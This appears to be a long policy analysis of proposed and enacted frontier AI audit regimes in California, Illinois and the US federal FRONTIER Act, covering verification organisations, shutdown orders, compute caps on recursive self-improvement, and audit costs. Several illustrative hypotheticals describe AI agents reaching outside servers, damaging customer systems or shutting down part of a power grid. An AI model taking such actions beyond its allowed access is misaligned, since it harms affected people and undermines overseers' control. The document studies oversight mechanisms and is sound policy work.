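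SB 813 adds a voluntary, higher tier of auditor, the independent verification organization (IVO). An auditor can apply for this designation by showing expertise in assessing the risks of AI models and in choosing the methods for doing so. An IVO must report every year to the agency and the legislature on its methods, governance and any funding that could affect its independence. The designation could be useful in Illinois too, where the law requires auditors to have "demonstrated competence" but assigns nobody to certify it.

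The law changed a great deal before it passed. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), a record of the bill's versions, shows that the first version would have let the attorney general approve private bodies to certify AI models. To be approved, a body would have needed a plan that ensured "acceptable mitigation of risk", which is close to an adequacy assessment. If someone sued the developer of a certified model over an injury or property damage, the court would have presumed that the developer took reasonable care unless the plaintiff could show otherwise.

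That exchange would have given developers a strong reason to get certified, but also a reason to look for the most lenient certifier, since any approved body's certificate would have earned the same protection. The final law has no such presumption. If someone sues a company over harm from an AI model, the fact that the company was audited under the law is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. Mondaq says the meaning is unclear but suggests that courts may treat an audit as a point in the company's favour.

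An audit could also hurt the company in a lawsuit. Suppose an auditor warns in May that a developer's agents can reach outside servers, the developer does nothing, and in August an agent damages a customer's systems. The customer's lawyers could use the May report to argue that the developer knew of the risk. A company confident of a good result therefore has some reason to buy an audit under SB 813, but one that suspects a serious problem may avoid an audit to keep the problem out of writing, even though it needs one more.

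The definition of a covered audit also seems to have narrowed. An earlier draft of SB 813 included assessments against an "advanced safety standard" as well as checks of compliance with state law, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. Mondaq's account of the final laws mentions only controls needed for compliance. IVOs may still assess wider risks, but the laws don't require anyone to request those assessments.

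On 18 September Newsom signed Executive Order N-9-26, which brought several deadlines forward. SB 813 had given the agency until 1 January 2028 to set up the IVO system. The order requires it to publish the application requirements and approval criteria by 1 May 2027. Mondaq gives both 1 May and 1 December 2027 as the deadline for opening the register of auditors. Compulsory registration still begins in 2029.

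The order also asked the agency to consult national experts and make recommendations by 16 November. They were to consider placing IVOs inside frontier laboratories, having IVOs verify companies' frameworks and risk assessments, creating a "kill switch" that the government could verify, and widening incident reports to cover loss of control.

### The proposals of November 2026

Newsom's office released the resulting report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, on 18 November. According to Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), the Government Operations Agency developed it after consulting the state's Office of Emergency Services and four outside experts (Jason Goldman, Gillian Hadfield, Alondra Nelson and Rob Reich), though some coverage attributes it to a panel of experts. Everything in the report is a proposal that would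 require new laws, and California's legislators could begin introducing bills on 7 December.

The largest change would be compulsory verification. The state would set baseline standards for safety, security and transparency, and independent organisations would check companies against them during training, development and deployment. UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, which relays a report by Anadolu Agency, adds that licensed IVOs would turn the standards into test procedures and give regulators their unredacted findings. These provisions would avoid the main faults of the Illinois audit, under which a company can pass by meeting an undemanding framework of its own and can black out parts of the report before officials read it.

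| | Illinois, from 2028 | California, laws already passed | California, November proposals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does a developer need outside checks? | Yes, every year | No | Yes, throughout training, development and deployment |
| Who may carry them out? | Any independent third party with demonstrated competence | Registered auditors from 2029; IVO status is optional | IVOs with a state licence |
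| Who chooses the auditor? | The developer | The developer | Possibly the state |
| What standard applies? | Section 10 of the Act and the developer's own framework | The state law in question | Baseline standards set by the state |
| What do officials receive? | A redacted report | IVOs' annual reports on their methods and funding | Unredacted findings |

The state could revoke the licence of an IVO that lost its independence or expertise. CalMatters reports that, under the Californian proposal, the state should also "consider" assigning evaluations to auditors instead of letting companies hire them. This would address the pressure that Saurous described, because an auditor would no longer need the company's goodwill to get its next assignment. In a randomised experiment in India that combined assignment with other safeguards, assigned pollution auditors reported more truthfully than those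 that factories chose. The proposal's wording is weak, though, and companies could persuade legislators to leave assignment out.

A surcharge on the fees that companies pay auditors would help fund CalCompute, a planned public cloud for people who can't otherwise afford large amounts of computing power. The cause is reasonable, but audit fees are an odd thing to tax. A surcharge set as a share of the fee would be highest for the company that bought the most thorough audit, which would give companies one more reason to ask for a smaller one. A levy on revenue or computing power would raise money without making thorough audits more expensive.

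The proposals also cover recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design more capable successors with little or no human help. Developers would have to disclose how much compute they use to automate AI development, and California could cap that amount. This would be a new kind of compute reporting because it would cover what the chips are used for, whereas the cancelled federal rule would have required developers to report the size of their training runs.

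The amount of compute a laboratory uses for automated research is much harder to check than its total use. A cloud company's records show how many chips the laboratory used last week, but not whether an AI agent or an engineer designed the experiments. Many experiments would involve both. If an engineer picks the question and an agent writes the code, runs it overnight and chooses the next test, legislators would need to decide how much of the compute counts as automated. A rough definition applied consistently would be enough for a disclosure rule, because officials could at least see whether the figure was rising. A cap would give companies a reason to label experiments as human-led, so inspectors would need a reliable record of everything the company's chips had done. Brundage and colleagues didn't expect audits with that kind of record to be possible before early 2027.

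Companies would also have to show that they can shut down their models. If a company refused to contain a dangerous system, the state could order a halt. Officials would need compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk of losing human control. The order would take effect immediately, but the developer could challenge it in court and ask for a temporary injunction. Officials would have to use the least restrictive measure that removed the danger and lift the order once it had passed. The Office of Emergency Services would investigate afterwards.

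More modest proposals would cut California's deadline for reporting critical incidents from 15 days to 48 hours and extend the state's whistleblower protections to contractors and former employees. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra, who takes office in January, has promised to move quickly on incident reporting and shutdown powers. Tino Cuéllar, Anthropic's chief global affairs officer and a co-author of *Trust but Verify*, said the company was encouraged by the attention to independent evaluation, but he didn't endorse the full list of proposals.

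### The case against the proposals

*Trust but Verify* came out eight days before the proposals and doesn't address them, but its warning that premature rules can entrench ineffective policy in a field that changes as fast as AI applies to them. A state standard might require a test that is sensible in 2027 but that every model passes easily by 2029, while auditors still spend hours documenting the results. Having IVOs write the test procedures reduces this danger, since a private body can usually revise a test faster than a legislature can revise a law. Ziosi and the other contributors also see danger in waiting, and they expect California to need a stronger system of outside evaluation. Their argument supports standards that are easy to change more than it supports having none.

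There may not be enough auditors, because checks throughout development need people who understand frontier models and don't work for the companies that build them. Licensing would exclude some of the weaker candidates without adding any strong ones. If the law took effect before there were enough IVOs, the state would have to delay enforcement, accept shallow audits or hold up companies that had done nothing wrong. Starting with the few largest developers could avoid much of this. But the governor's office says that the baseline standards should apply to all AI companies, while UA.News says that they are for major developers of advanced models. Applying them to all AI companies would be expensive and fairly pointless for a start-up that builds a scheduling assistant.

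If a hospital or a bank relies on a model, using the shutdown power on mistaken evidence could do real harm before a judge hears the case. The proposed safeguards are sensible, but they depend on officials interpreting technical evidence correctly within hours. A governor might also be tempted to use the power against a company that had become a political opponent. The order would work best against a model that runs only on its developer's servers, and would do little about weights that someone had already copied and was running in another country.

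Some objections apply to any state law. Levi and colleagues call the state rules an emerging patchwork and note that Illinois acted despite strong opposition from the Trump administration. The three existing laws overlap considerably, which weakens the patchwork objection. SB 813 requires the agency to accept audits prepared for substantially similar requirements, and Illinois will let a developer comply with an equivalent federal law instead if the state's emergency management agency has designated one. The November proposals would undo some of that uniformity, since a company could then need an annual audit against its own framework for Illinois and continuous checks against state standards for California.

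Opponents may do better in court than in Congress or California's legislature. Rob Wiblin, a podcast host who supports the proposals, thinks a legal challenge is a bigger threat to them than Congress. He points out in *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI* that federal legislators seem unlikely to override state AI laws soon, and that Democrats hold more than two thirds of the seats in both houses of California's legislature. A company could argue that a shutdown order or a cap on research compute reaches far beyond the state's borders. The rules for auditors look easier to defend because states have long licensed accountants and other professionals, whereas a cap would restrict the research a company may do with its own computers.

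## Federal audits in the United States: the White House accord and the FRONTIER Act

No federal law requires AI developers to hire an auditor. The Trump administration has relied on a voluntary accord with six companies, while a House bill, the FRONTIER Act, would require two kinds of outside checks.

### The accord and the embedded evaluators

President Trump and six company leaders signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. ("Super intelligence" is the administration's new name for AI.) Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* lists the companies as Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. The accord has four layers:

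1. The company monitors its models for dangerous capabilities during training and deployment, and makes sure that they don't hack into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and fixes any faults.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls are "operating as intended".
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from the internal team and the auditor, and makes sure that the company deals with the problems they find.

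Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the accord's terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The accord has no legal force, though Trump called it "morally binding". Its text says only that "over time, it may make sense" to turn the steps into law.

The audit under the accord is close to a compliance audit. A company that built its monitoring to catch only crude attacks could pass, because the monitoring would be working as intended. The auditor reports to the board committee, and none of the four layers requires the company to show the report to the public or a regulator.

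The accord also leaves open who may do the audit. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that it doesn't define independence or explain how to handle conflicts of interest, so a firm could help design a company's controls and then audit them. Desai's firm sells AI audits and would gain from stricter rules about who is qualified, but her description of the gap is accurate. Business Standard's *US AI accord* adds that the accord names no common auditor or testing method.

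The signatories agreed to meet regularly to set standards, which could fill some of these gaps. However, Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) warns that the meetings may raise antitrust concerns. By late October, plaintiffs had sued over the companies' alleged coordination to "pace" AI development. A company facing such a suit may hesitate to agree with its rivals on how much testing is enough.

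Anthropic and OpenAI had made a more demanding promise earlier in September. In his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to hosting embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside the laboratory. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged to match him. An embedded evaluator could be in the building when a manager decides to skip a test before a launch, while an annual auditor has to reconstruct such decisions from records. But someone who shares an office with a safety team for a year may come to see its problems the way the team does. The value of the pledges depends on which systems the evaluators can see and whether they can publish findings the company dislikes.

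The main federal step since the accord has been the Super Intelligence Force, which Trump announced on 4 October. Its leaders include Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, and it has until 1 February 2027 to report on AI's risks and opportunities. It coordinates policy and doesn't audit anyone. In the private sector, Desai reports that the accountants' body AICPA and the certifier AIUC have announced a joint service that combines a standard security examination with quarterly tests of AI agents. A signatory could use it for part of the third layer, but tests of agents would reveal little about how a laboratory handles its unreleased models.

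### Which companies the FRONTIER Act would cover

The FRONTIER Act began as part of the Great American AI Act, a 269-page draft that Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released on 4 June 2026. The draft would have required twice-yearly audits of the leading laboratories and frozen state laws on AI development for three years. According to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026), House Democrats rejected it within hours. The sponsors then split up the draft, and the safety provisions became the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925. Obernolte introduced it on 23 July with five original cosponsors, including Trahan, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

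The text before the U.S. House of Representatives divides developers into three tiers. Developers in each tier also have the duties of the tiers above it in the table.

| Tier | Who is in it | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Trained, or began training, a model with more than 10^26 operations | Publish a report on each new model; report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
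| Large frontier developer | Also had revenue above $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over 36 months | Publish and follow a safety framework; register; hire a compliance auditor every year |
| Very large frontier developer | Also had revenue above $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion on AI development over 36 months | Retain a licensed IVO for continuous adequacy assessment |

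The test for large developers covers many companies that the Illinois audit would not, since that audit applies only above $500 million in annual revenue. A laboratory that spent $3 billion and earned $40 million over three years would still avoid the federal audit. The bill also counts spending on security and evaluation towards its spending thresholds, so a developer just below $10 billion could move up a tier by spending more on safety. Few companies would cut safety work for that reason, but Congress could easily exclude this spending from the thresholds.

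The Commerce Department could raise the compute and money thresholds but not lower them, even if better algorithms made smaller training runs dangerous.

The annual compliance audit closely resembles the one in Illinois, with some improvements. The auditor could see systems and interview staff as well as read documents, and Commerce would set minimum requirements for safety frameworks, so a company could not pass simply by promising very little. A company could black out parts of the published report but would have to send Commerce the full version.

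### Licensing the verifiers

A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, appointed by the Secretary of Commerce, would license the IVOs. An applicant would submit a plan that sets out its tests and benchmarks, how it would update them and prescribe repairs, and the qualifications of its staff and subcontractors. Before granting a licence, the Under Secretary would have to find that every part of the plan was adequate and that the applicant had shown its independence from the AI industry.

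The bill leaves most of the rules on conflicts of interest to the Under Secretary, who must require IVOs to disclose their funding sources and to review their own staff and leaders for ties to the industry. For the compliance audit, the bill itself contains the same bans on financial interests and result-based fees as the Illinois law. The section on IVOs contains neither ban, although the Under Secretary could add both.

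The bill requires a very large developer to "retain" an IVO, which implies that the developer chooses one from the licensed list and pays it. As in Illinois, the developer could switch to another after a critical report. The bill doesn't require Commerce to assign IVOs to developers, as California may do, or to collect the fees and pay the IVOs.

None of this would start quickly. If the bill became law on 1 July 2027, Commerce would have until 28 December to write the licensing rules. A very large developer would have to retain an IVO within a year of Commerce licensing the first one able to take a client. If Commerce issued that license on 1 July 2028, the developer would have until 1 July 2029 to retain an IVO, and the first assessment might not arrive until January 2030. If no applicant qualified for a license, developers would never have to retain an IVO.

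### What an assessment involves

An IVO would judge whether the developer's framework, management, monitoring and repairs were adequate, including for models the developer uses only internally. It could ask for unredacted records, staff interviews and access to systems. The developer could impose only narrow security rules, and the IVO would have to describe in its report any serious limits on its access. The bill doesn't specify whether access to "systems" includes the model's weights.

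The IVO would decide how often to report, but would have to do so at least once every six months. It would send each report to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time, so the developer could not negotiate over the wording of a finished report before the government saw it. The developer would then have 14 days to describe its planned repairs, and the IVO would have another 7 days to give a signed opinion on whether they were adequate. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer would have to send that opinion to the Under Secretary and publish a redacted copy of the report.

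The standard compares expected benefits with expected risks, and it could permit very dangerous models. If a developer expects $500 billion in benefits from a model with a 10% chance of causing $1 trillion in damage, the model would pass, because the expected damage is only $100 billion. The IVO would also have to estimate the benefits, and its main source would be the company that wanted to sell the model.

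Developers could pay up to $1 million a day for refusing access, skipping an assessment or misleading Commerce. A refusal that lasted a year could cost $365 million, compared with a maximum of $3 million for a repeat violation in Illinois. However, the bill sets no penalty for ignoring an IVO's recommendations. The Under Secretary must write rules about when "corrective action" is compulsory, which might address this. Fathom (2026), a non-profit that developed the IVO idea and supports the bill, wants the government to have more ways to make companies fix problems before a catastrophe is imminent.

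### When an IVO loses its licence

Under the bill, the Under Secretary must revoke an IVO's licence after finding that a model the IVO verified failed to achieve acceptable mitigation of catastrophic risk. The IVO can keep its licence if it proves that it had reported the weakness and recommended an adequate repair, and that the failure happened because the developer didn't make the repair.

Suppose that in March an IVO assesses an AI agent that manages computer networks, and in August the agent shuts down part of a power grid. The Under Secretary finds that the safeguards were inadequate. The IVO keeps its licence if it had warned about the agent's access to outside systems and the developer had ignored the warning. It loses the licence if it missed the problem, even if no test available in March would have found it, or if the developer made the repair it recommended but the repair didn't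 work.

An IVO would therefore have good reason to search hard for flaws and to keep searching after filing a report. If it learned something in June that undermined its March findings, it would have seven days to file a supplemental report, and a warning in that report would count in its defence.

The same rule rewards excessive caution. An IVO that listed 200 possible weaknesses and recommended a costly repair for each could probably point to the relevant one after an accident. An IVO would also be safer calling the developer's planned repairs inadequate every time, because if it approved them and they failed, it could hardly blame the developer. If every IVO behaved like this, the Under Secretary would receive many alarming reports and have little idea which were urgent.

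Commercial pressure works in the opposite direction. If an IVO has five clients that pay equal fees, and a harsh report is certain to drive one away, that report would cut its income by a fifth. A lenient report would keep the client but risk the licence, and with it all the income. Leniency is therefore more profitable whenever the chance of losing the licence is below 20%. Because catastrophes are rare, the IVO might expect the chance to be well below that. This calculation ignores professional pride and reputation, but it shows why a severe penalty may not be enough to make an IVO careful.

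The IVO would have little else to lose. The bill sets no fines for IVOs and protects licensed ones from nearly all lawsuits over catastrophic harm. Victims or their representatives could sue only over death or serious injury caused by an IVO's wilful misconduct, and they would need clear and convincing evidence. Someone whose business was destroyed could not sue the IVO. Few organisations might take the work without some protection, but Congress could protect IVOs from lawsuits over honest mistakes and still let victims sue over gross carelessness.

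As drafted, the rule would probably produce long lists of flaws more reliably than good judgement about which flaws matter. It would be better for the Under Secretary to test IVOs before anyone gets hurt. The bill allows extra assessments to reproduce an earlier finding, so the Under Secretary could have a second IVO repeat a random sample of tests. A careless IVO would then face a real risk of being caught even in a year when no one was hurt. The bill could also give an IVO a defence if it had competently used the best methods available at the time, which would reduce the incentive to warn about everything.

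### What officials could see and stop

Under the bill, officials would receive safety reports, incident reports and, roughly every three months, a summary of the risks from models that each large developer uses internally. Commerce and the attorney general could also demand an IVO's unredacted report and supporting materials, which might include test logs or code samples, but only if the IVO had collected them. The bill would not let officials inspect compute, code or weights directly, and nobody would have to tell Commerce how much compute a training run used or where it took place. The European Commission, by contrast, can demand source code and run its own tests on a model.

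Despite this limited view, the Secretary of Commerce could issue a provisional order immediately stopping a model's development, release or internal use if the Secretary decided that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The developer would normally get notice and a chance to fix the problem first, but the Secretary could skip both if the danger was too urgent. The provisional order could last up to 45 days. A final order could last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it after a new finding. Violations could cost up to $10 million a day, and a person who wilfully broke an order could go to prison for up to ten years.

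A developer could ask Commerce for a hearing, but it generally could not go to court until there was a final order, though courts could hear constitutional claims sooner. This is harsher than California's proposed shutdown power, under which a developer could seek an injunction immediately. A mistaken order could keep a company's best model offline for more than a month, though in a real emergency even a week in court might be too long. In return, the bill would protect developers by barring all federal officials, including the president, from using any other law to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk.

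An IVO would have to alert the Secretary within 72 hours of finding such a danger. The Secretary would then decide whether to shut down a model that government employees might never have examined. A small team of government testers with access to the models would make the Secretary more likely to issue good orders and refuse to issue bad ones.

### Preemption of state law

The bill would also stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers covering disclosure about catastrophic risk, outside audits of how developers handle that risk, and incident reporting. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that, according to Trahan's office, this would federalise the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois. Because of the word "new", a state could argue that the bill would not block a law it passed in 2025 or 2026.

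The FRONTIER Act would preempt less state law than the June draft, which would also have overridden California's rules on disclosing training data. But the draft's preemption would have expired after three years unless Congress renewed it, while the Act's has no end date. States could still protect children, regulate how businesses use AI and enforce general laws. They might also keep some of the powers California is considering, because a shutdown order or a cap on research compute doesn't clearly fall into any of the three areas the Act preempts. State attorneys general could opt in to receive reports and sue developers under the federal law.

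A single federal audit would spare companies from preparing for several overlapping state ones. But Congress could block the state audits years before the federal assessments begin. On the timetable above, preemption would apply from July 2027, but the first IVO report might not arrive until 2030. Illinois would have to abandon its 2028 audit, and the federal compliance audit would be the only outside check in the meantime. Congress could avoid this by letting state audit laws stand until the first federal assessments were complete.

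### Supporters and opponents

Like California's proposals, the bill leaves the test methods to IVOs, which can revise them faster than lawmakers. Fathom expects competition between IVOs to improve the tests, but developers choose their IVO and may prefer the one that causes the least trouble. The L.A. Times article *This California Republican has a plan for controlling AI* (2026) calls the bill the strongest federal proposal so far and quotes AI researcher Roman Yampolskiy calling it a "positive step".

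amuse on X's *National AI Rules Should Not Become a Privilege for Incumbents*, an opinion newsletter, worries that a shortage of approved assessors could slow new companies and protect established ones. The shortage is a real risk, and the bill would have the Government Accountability Office study the market every year. But the IVO requirement would fall on the established companies, and the bill gives an IVO no power to block a release. A new laboratory would be more likely to struggle with the compliance audit, for which it would compete with much richer companies for the same few experts.

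Representative Josh Gottheimer argues that outside audits alone are not enough and wants mandatory government review of the most advanced models. Government reviewers would not depend on developers for fees, and they would give officials direct knowledge that the FRONTIER Act does not provide. But they would need salaries competitive with the laboratories', and a future administration could pressure them. The two approaches could be combined, with IVOs doing the regular assessments and government staff repeating some of the most important tests.

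### Where the bill stood in December 2026

The bill went to the House Energy and Commerce Committee. In September, Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and thought a combined AI bill might be eligible for a floor vote in December. In the November elections, Democrats won control of both houses of Congress from January, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate.

By 1 December, Trahan was rewriting the bill and might go ahead without Obernolte, who had not agreed to the changes, according to a Politico report that Lau and colleagues summarise. Her version would preempt only state laws less strict than the federal one, so Illinois or California could set stricter rules. It would also expand incident reporting and add disclosure and audit requirements for recursive self-improvement.

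If the bill doesn't pass before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, it will lapse, and its sponsors would have to reintroduce it and take it through committee again. Democrats could pass Trahan's version in the House without Republican votes, but in the Senate they would normally need four Republicans to reach the 60 votes that end debate. If Trump vetoed the bill, its supporters would need two thirds of both houses to override him, or 290 representatives and 67 senators if everyone voted. Republicans could ask for broader preemption in return for their support.

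## What an audit costs an AI laboratory

No laboratory or auditor appears to have published the price of a full audit of a frontier developer. Existing estimates cover related work, such as answering government surveys or evaluating a single model. They are good enough to distinguish large costs from small ones, but not to predict the price of a full audit.

### What a laboratory pays for

The price of an audit depends mostly on how thorough it is. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) describes a minimal review in which one of the Big Four accounting firms checks a company against its framework using public documents and organisation charts. In the most thorough version, which could easily cost many times as much, subject experts join the accountants, and the team also interviews staff and examines monitoring systems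 and code.

| Cost | What it covers | Assurance or safety spending? |
|---|---|---|
| Fees | The auditor's time and expenses | Assurance |
| Staff time | Interviews, finding documents, legal checks, management attention | Assurance |
| Secure access | Reading rooms, restricted accounts, logs of what auditors open, background checks | Mostly assurance, though better logs can also protect weights |
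| Compute for tests | Running the model, often many thousands of times | Assurance if the test repeats a known result; arguably safety if it finds a new danger |
| Remediation | Repairing what the auditor finds | Safety |
| Release delay | Sales lost or postponed | Assurance if the company is waiting for a report; safety if it is waiting for a repair |
| Leaks | Possible loss of weights, plans or trade secrets | Neither, because it is a risk and not a budget item |

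Reviewers usually charge for their time, so a company pays more if its records are scattered across several teams. The time its own staff spend on the audit doesn't appear on any invoice, but it may be the hardest cost to avoid. Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* quotes Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited about 30 AI companies. Chiodo thinks that giving an auditor a million documents is as useless as giving none, and that auditors "need access to people, primarily". The people who can explain how a model was tested would often otherwise be testing the next model.

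Homewood and colleagues suggest that companies appoint one person to deal with the reviewers and that they check their own compliance beforehand. This moves some of the work from the reviewers to the staff, but it lets the company fix simple problems before paying outsiders to find them.

Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reports that tests of models' hacking skills are becoming prohibitively expensive because larger tests use more compute. METR's inquiry into the Hugging Face attack used about $400,000 worth of tokens.

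The cost of leaks is the hardest to estimate. Homewood and colleagues cite a study that found 247 security incidents caused by third parties at public companies between 2000 and 2020. That is about 12 a year among thousands of companies, and the count covers every kind of third party, so leaks through auditors appear to be rare. But few of those companies had a single file as valuable as a frontier model's weights.

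Some laboratories already pay some of these costs. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) finds that Anthropic has committed to outside compliance reviews about once a year, and the Emirati company G42 to annual external audits. OpenAI promises outside checks of its security controls and safeguards, but not of whether it follows its framework. Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had not committed to independent audits. A compulsory audit would therefore add less to Anthropic's costs than to xAI's, unless the law required a much deeper review than the procedural one Anthropic has promised.

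### An estimate for the EU's rules

The most detailed public estimate is in The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023), published while the EU was still negotiating the Act. The think tank estimated that complying with the strictest draft of the rules for general-purpose models would cost between 0.07% and 1.34% of the total investment in a model, depending on the model's size.

| | Model trained with 10^24 FLOP | Model trained with 10^26 FLOP |
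|---|---|---|
| Extra internal evaluations | €363,000 | €644,000 |
| Outside evaluations | €101,000 | €410,000 |
| Documentation and quality management | €360,000 | €360,000 |
| Total compliance cost | €824,000 | €1.41 million |
| Investment in the model | €61 million | €1,993 million |
| Compliance as a share of investment | 1.34% | 0.07% |

For internal evaluations, The Future Society assumed five extra staff on San Francisco salaries, working for three months on the smaller model and a little over five months on the larger one. It assumed an outside evaluator would charge $3,000 a day per expert and work ten expert-days a month, for one month on the smaller model and three on the larger. The developer would assign the equivalent of one and a half of its own staff to help. The smaller model was given a 10% chance of failing and needing a second evaluation, and the larger a 90% chance. The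 documentation figure came from the European Commission's estimates for other AI systems.

On these assumptions, evaluating a model of the most advanced kind takes 30 expert-days and costs $90,000 in expert fees. An audit involves much more work, because an Illinois auditor has to examine how the whole company behaves over a year, while this estimate covers tests and paperwork for one model. The estimate also has no separate item for compute and leaves out release delays.

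The investment figures are probably too high because they count the full purchase price of the chips, which a developer can use for several models. Hardware made up €413 million of the estimated €457 million invested in GPT-4. If the hardware cost were split evenly across four such models, compliance would cost about 0.7% of the investment in GPT-4 instead of 0.22%.

Poleg's *The price of the frontier* uses Epoch AI's data to show that the cost of the largest training run has grown about tenfold since GPT-4. An audit would also have to become about ten times as expensive to equal the same share of that cost.

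The Future Society used its estimate to argue for stricter rules, so it had a reason to want a low figure. Its main conclusion still holds up well, because even if the true cost for the larger model were ten times the estimate, €14 million would be 0.7% of the investment. The percentage is more reliable than the amount in euros, which is a poor guide to what an auditor would charge in 2028.

### Official estimates and estimates by language models

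Governments often base their estimates of compliance costs on the hours companies will need. In *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?*, published by the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, Rinehart (2025) compared three of these government estimates with estimates from language models. He told ChatGPT, Claude and Grok to act as a compliance officer and estimate the hours a company would need.

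The rules were the Commerce Department's abandoned proposal for reporting large training runs and two California privacy rules, one on assessing the risks of handling personal data and the other on letting consumers opt out of automated decisions.

| Hours per company in the first year | Official | ChatGPT | Claude and Grok |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commerce reporting rule | 333 | 280 | 1,140 (Claude), 380 (Grok) |
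| California risk assessments | 120 | 90–250 | 400–580 |
| California automated decisions | 240–360 | 80–300 | 450–730 |

The figure of 333 hours is BIS's total of 5,000 hours a year divided by 15, the most companies it expected to report. If only five had reported and the total had stayed the same, each would have needed 1,000 hours, close to Claude's estimate.

Rinehart concludes that official estimates are probably too low, though he calls all the estimates "heroic". The results support his conclusion only in part, since ChatGPT's estimate for the Commerce rule was below the official one and Grok's was only 14% above it. The models also had no records of what companies spent.

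He has better evidence that official figures are unreliable, but it doesn't show that they are always too low. In 2018 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reviewed 200 estimates of paperwork. One was too low by as much as $270 million, and another was too high by more than 12 million hours.

Three trade groups told BIS that 5,000 hours was far too low. The chief executive of a cryptocurrency payments company put the cost at $570,000 to $815,500 a year for each company. Even spread over Claude's 1,140 hours, the lower figure is $500 an hour. At the $101 an hour that California's economists used for lawyers, those hours would cost about $115,000.

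All these amounts are small for a company that can afford a training run of 10^26 FLOP. They also leave out the main work of an audit, which is checking what the company reports.

### A worked example

Suppose, for illustration, that a thorough audit costs $5 million. The nearest available benchmark for staffing is AVERI, Brundage's non-profit. Fortune reported that AVERI was trying to raise $13 million for 14 staff and two years of operations, or about $464,000 per person per year. At that rate, $5 million would pay for 22 people for nearly six months. AVERI is a think tank and doesn't sell audits, so a commercial firm's price could be quite different.

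Suppose also that the audit delays the release of a new model by two weeks, and that the model would have added 10% to the developer's annual revenue.

| | Developer at the Illinois threshold | Very large developer |
|---|---|---|
| Annual revenue | $500 million | $65 billion |
| $5 million audit as a share of revenue | 1% | 0.008% |
| Revenue postponed or lost in two weeks | $1.9 million | $249 million |

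The audit costs the smaller developer more than twice as much as the delay, while the delay costs the larger developer about 50 times as much as the audit. The two costs are equal for a developer with annual revenue of about $1.3 billion.

The delay figure is an upper estimate for a model of this value, because some customers would buy two weeks later and the company would save the cost of serving them in the meantime. But even if nine tenths of the larger developer's sales were only postponed, it would lose $25 million, or five times the price of the audit. It could lose more if customers switched permanently to a rival.

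A very large developer therefore has much more reason to shorten an audit than to bargain over the fee. Axios reports that some testers now get days instead of weeks with a model before its release. This is consistent with an audit's time costing more than its fee, although competition would push developers to release quickly even without audits.

The audit laws would not normally delay a release. The Illinois audit covers the past year and isn't tied to any launch, and under the FRONTIER Act a verifier could not block a launch. A delay would come from the company's decision to wait, or from a law requiring checks during development, such as the one proposed in California. A company could avoid some of the delay by giving auditors earlier versions of the model during training, but someone would still have to check that the results applied to the final version.

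A leak could also cost more than the fee. If stolen weights would cost the larger developer $10 billion, and the audit raised the chance of theft that year by one in a thousand, the expected loss would be $10 million. But the audit could save the company far more than it cost if the auditor found a security hole that a thief would otherwise have used.

### Too few auditors

Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) notes that the state's auditors must follow generally accepted auditing practice. Frontier AI has no generally accepted auditing practice. Malackowski and Malackowski's *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?* (2026) says the law describes a profession "that does not exist".

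The industry group TechNet made a similar complaint to Illinois lawmakers, objecting that private auditors would have to make "highly subjective" decisions without national standards, according to CBS News' *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark artificial intelligence accountability bill*. Representative Daniel Didech, the bill's House sponsor, replied that small specialist firms and the international accounting firms could do the audits.

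Didech is right that firms exist, but few have all the skills an audit needs. In Homewood and colleagues' comparison, the Big Four score high on compliance reviews and on handling secrets, but low on knowledge of frontier AI. Evaluators such as METR have that knowledge but had never done a compliance review. A joint team could cover both gaps, but it would make contracts more complicated and create some confusion over who is responsible for a mistake.

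Other trade groups called the Illinois requirement premature. *Show Your Work*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, answers that companies and auditors have until 2028 to prepare. This answer is convincing on methods, and an accounting firm can probably teach its staff a good deal about AI in 18 months. It is less convincing on frontier specialists, because the laboratories want to hire the same people. In 2023 Anthropic advertised a salary of up to about $459,000, at The Future Society's exchange rate, for a research job testing models for cyber risks. AVERI's whole budget per person, including rent and travel, is about the same.

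An audit needs many of these specialists. Chiodo told Krywko that an audit team needs every role that the development team has, since nobody can audit work they don't understand. Stein, Gandhi and colleagues estimated in *Public vs Private Bodies* (2024) that some tests could need up to a dozen auditors to collect evidence on a single threat. A dozen people working for a month would cost about $464,000 at AVERI's rate, so testing four threats this way would use more than a third of the $5 million before any review of the company's governance. Standard question sets run by software are much cheaper but less likely to reveal a danger that nobody has thought of.

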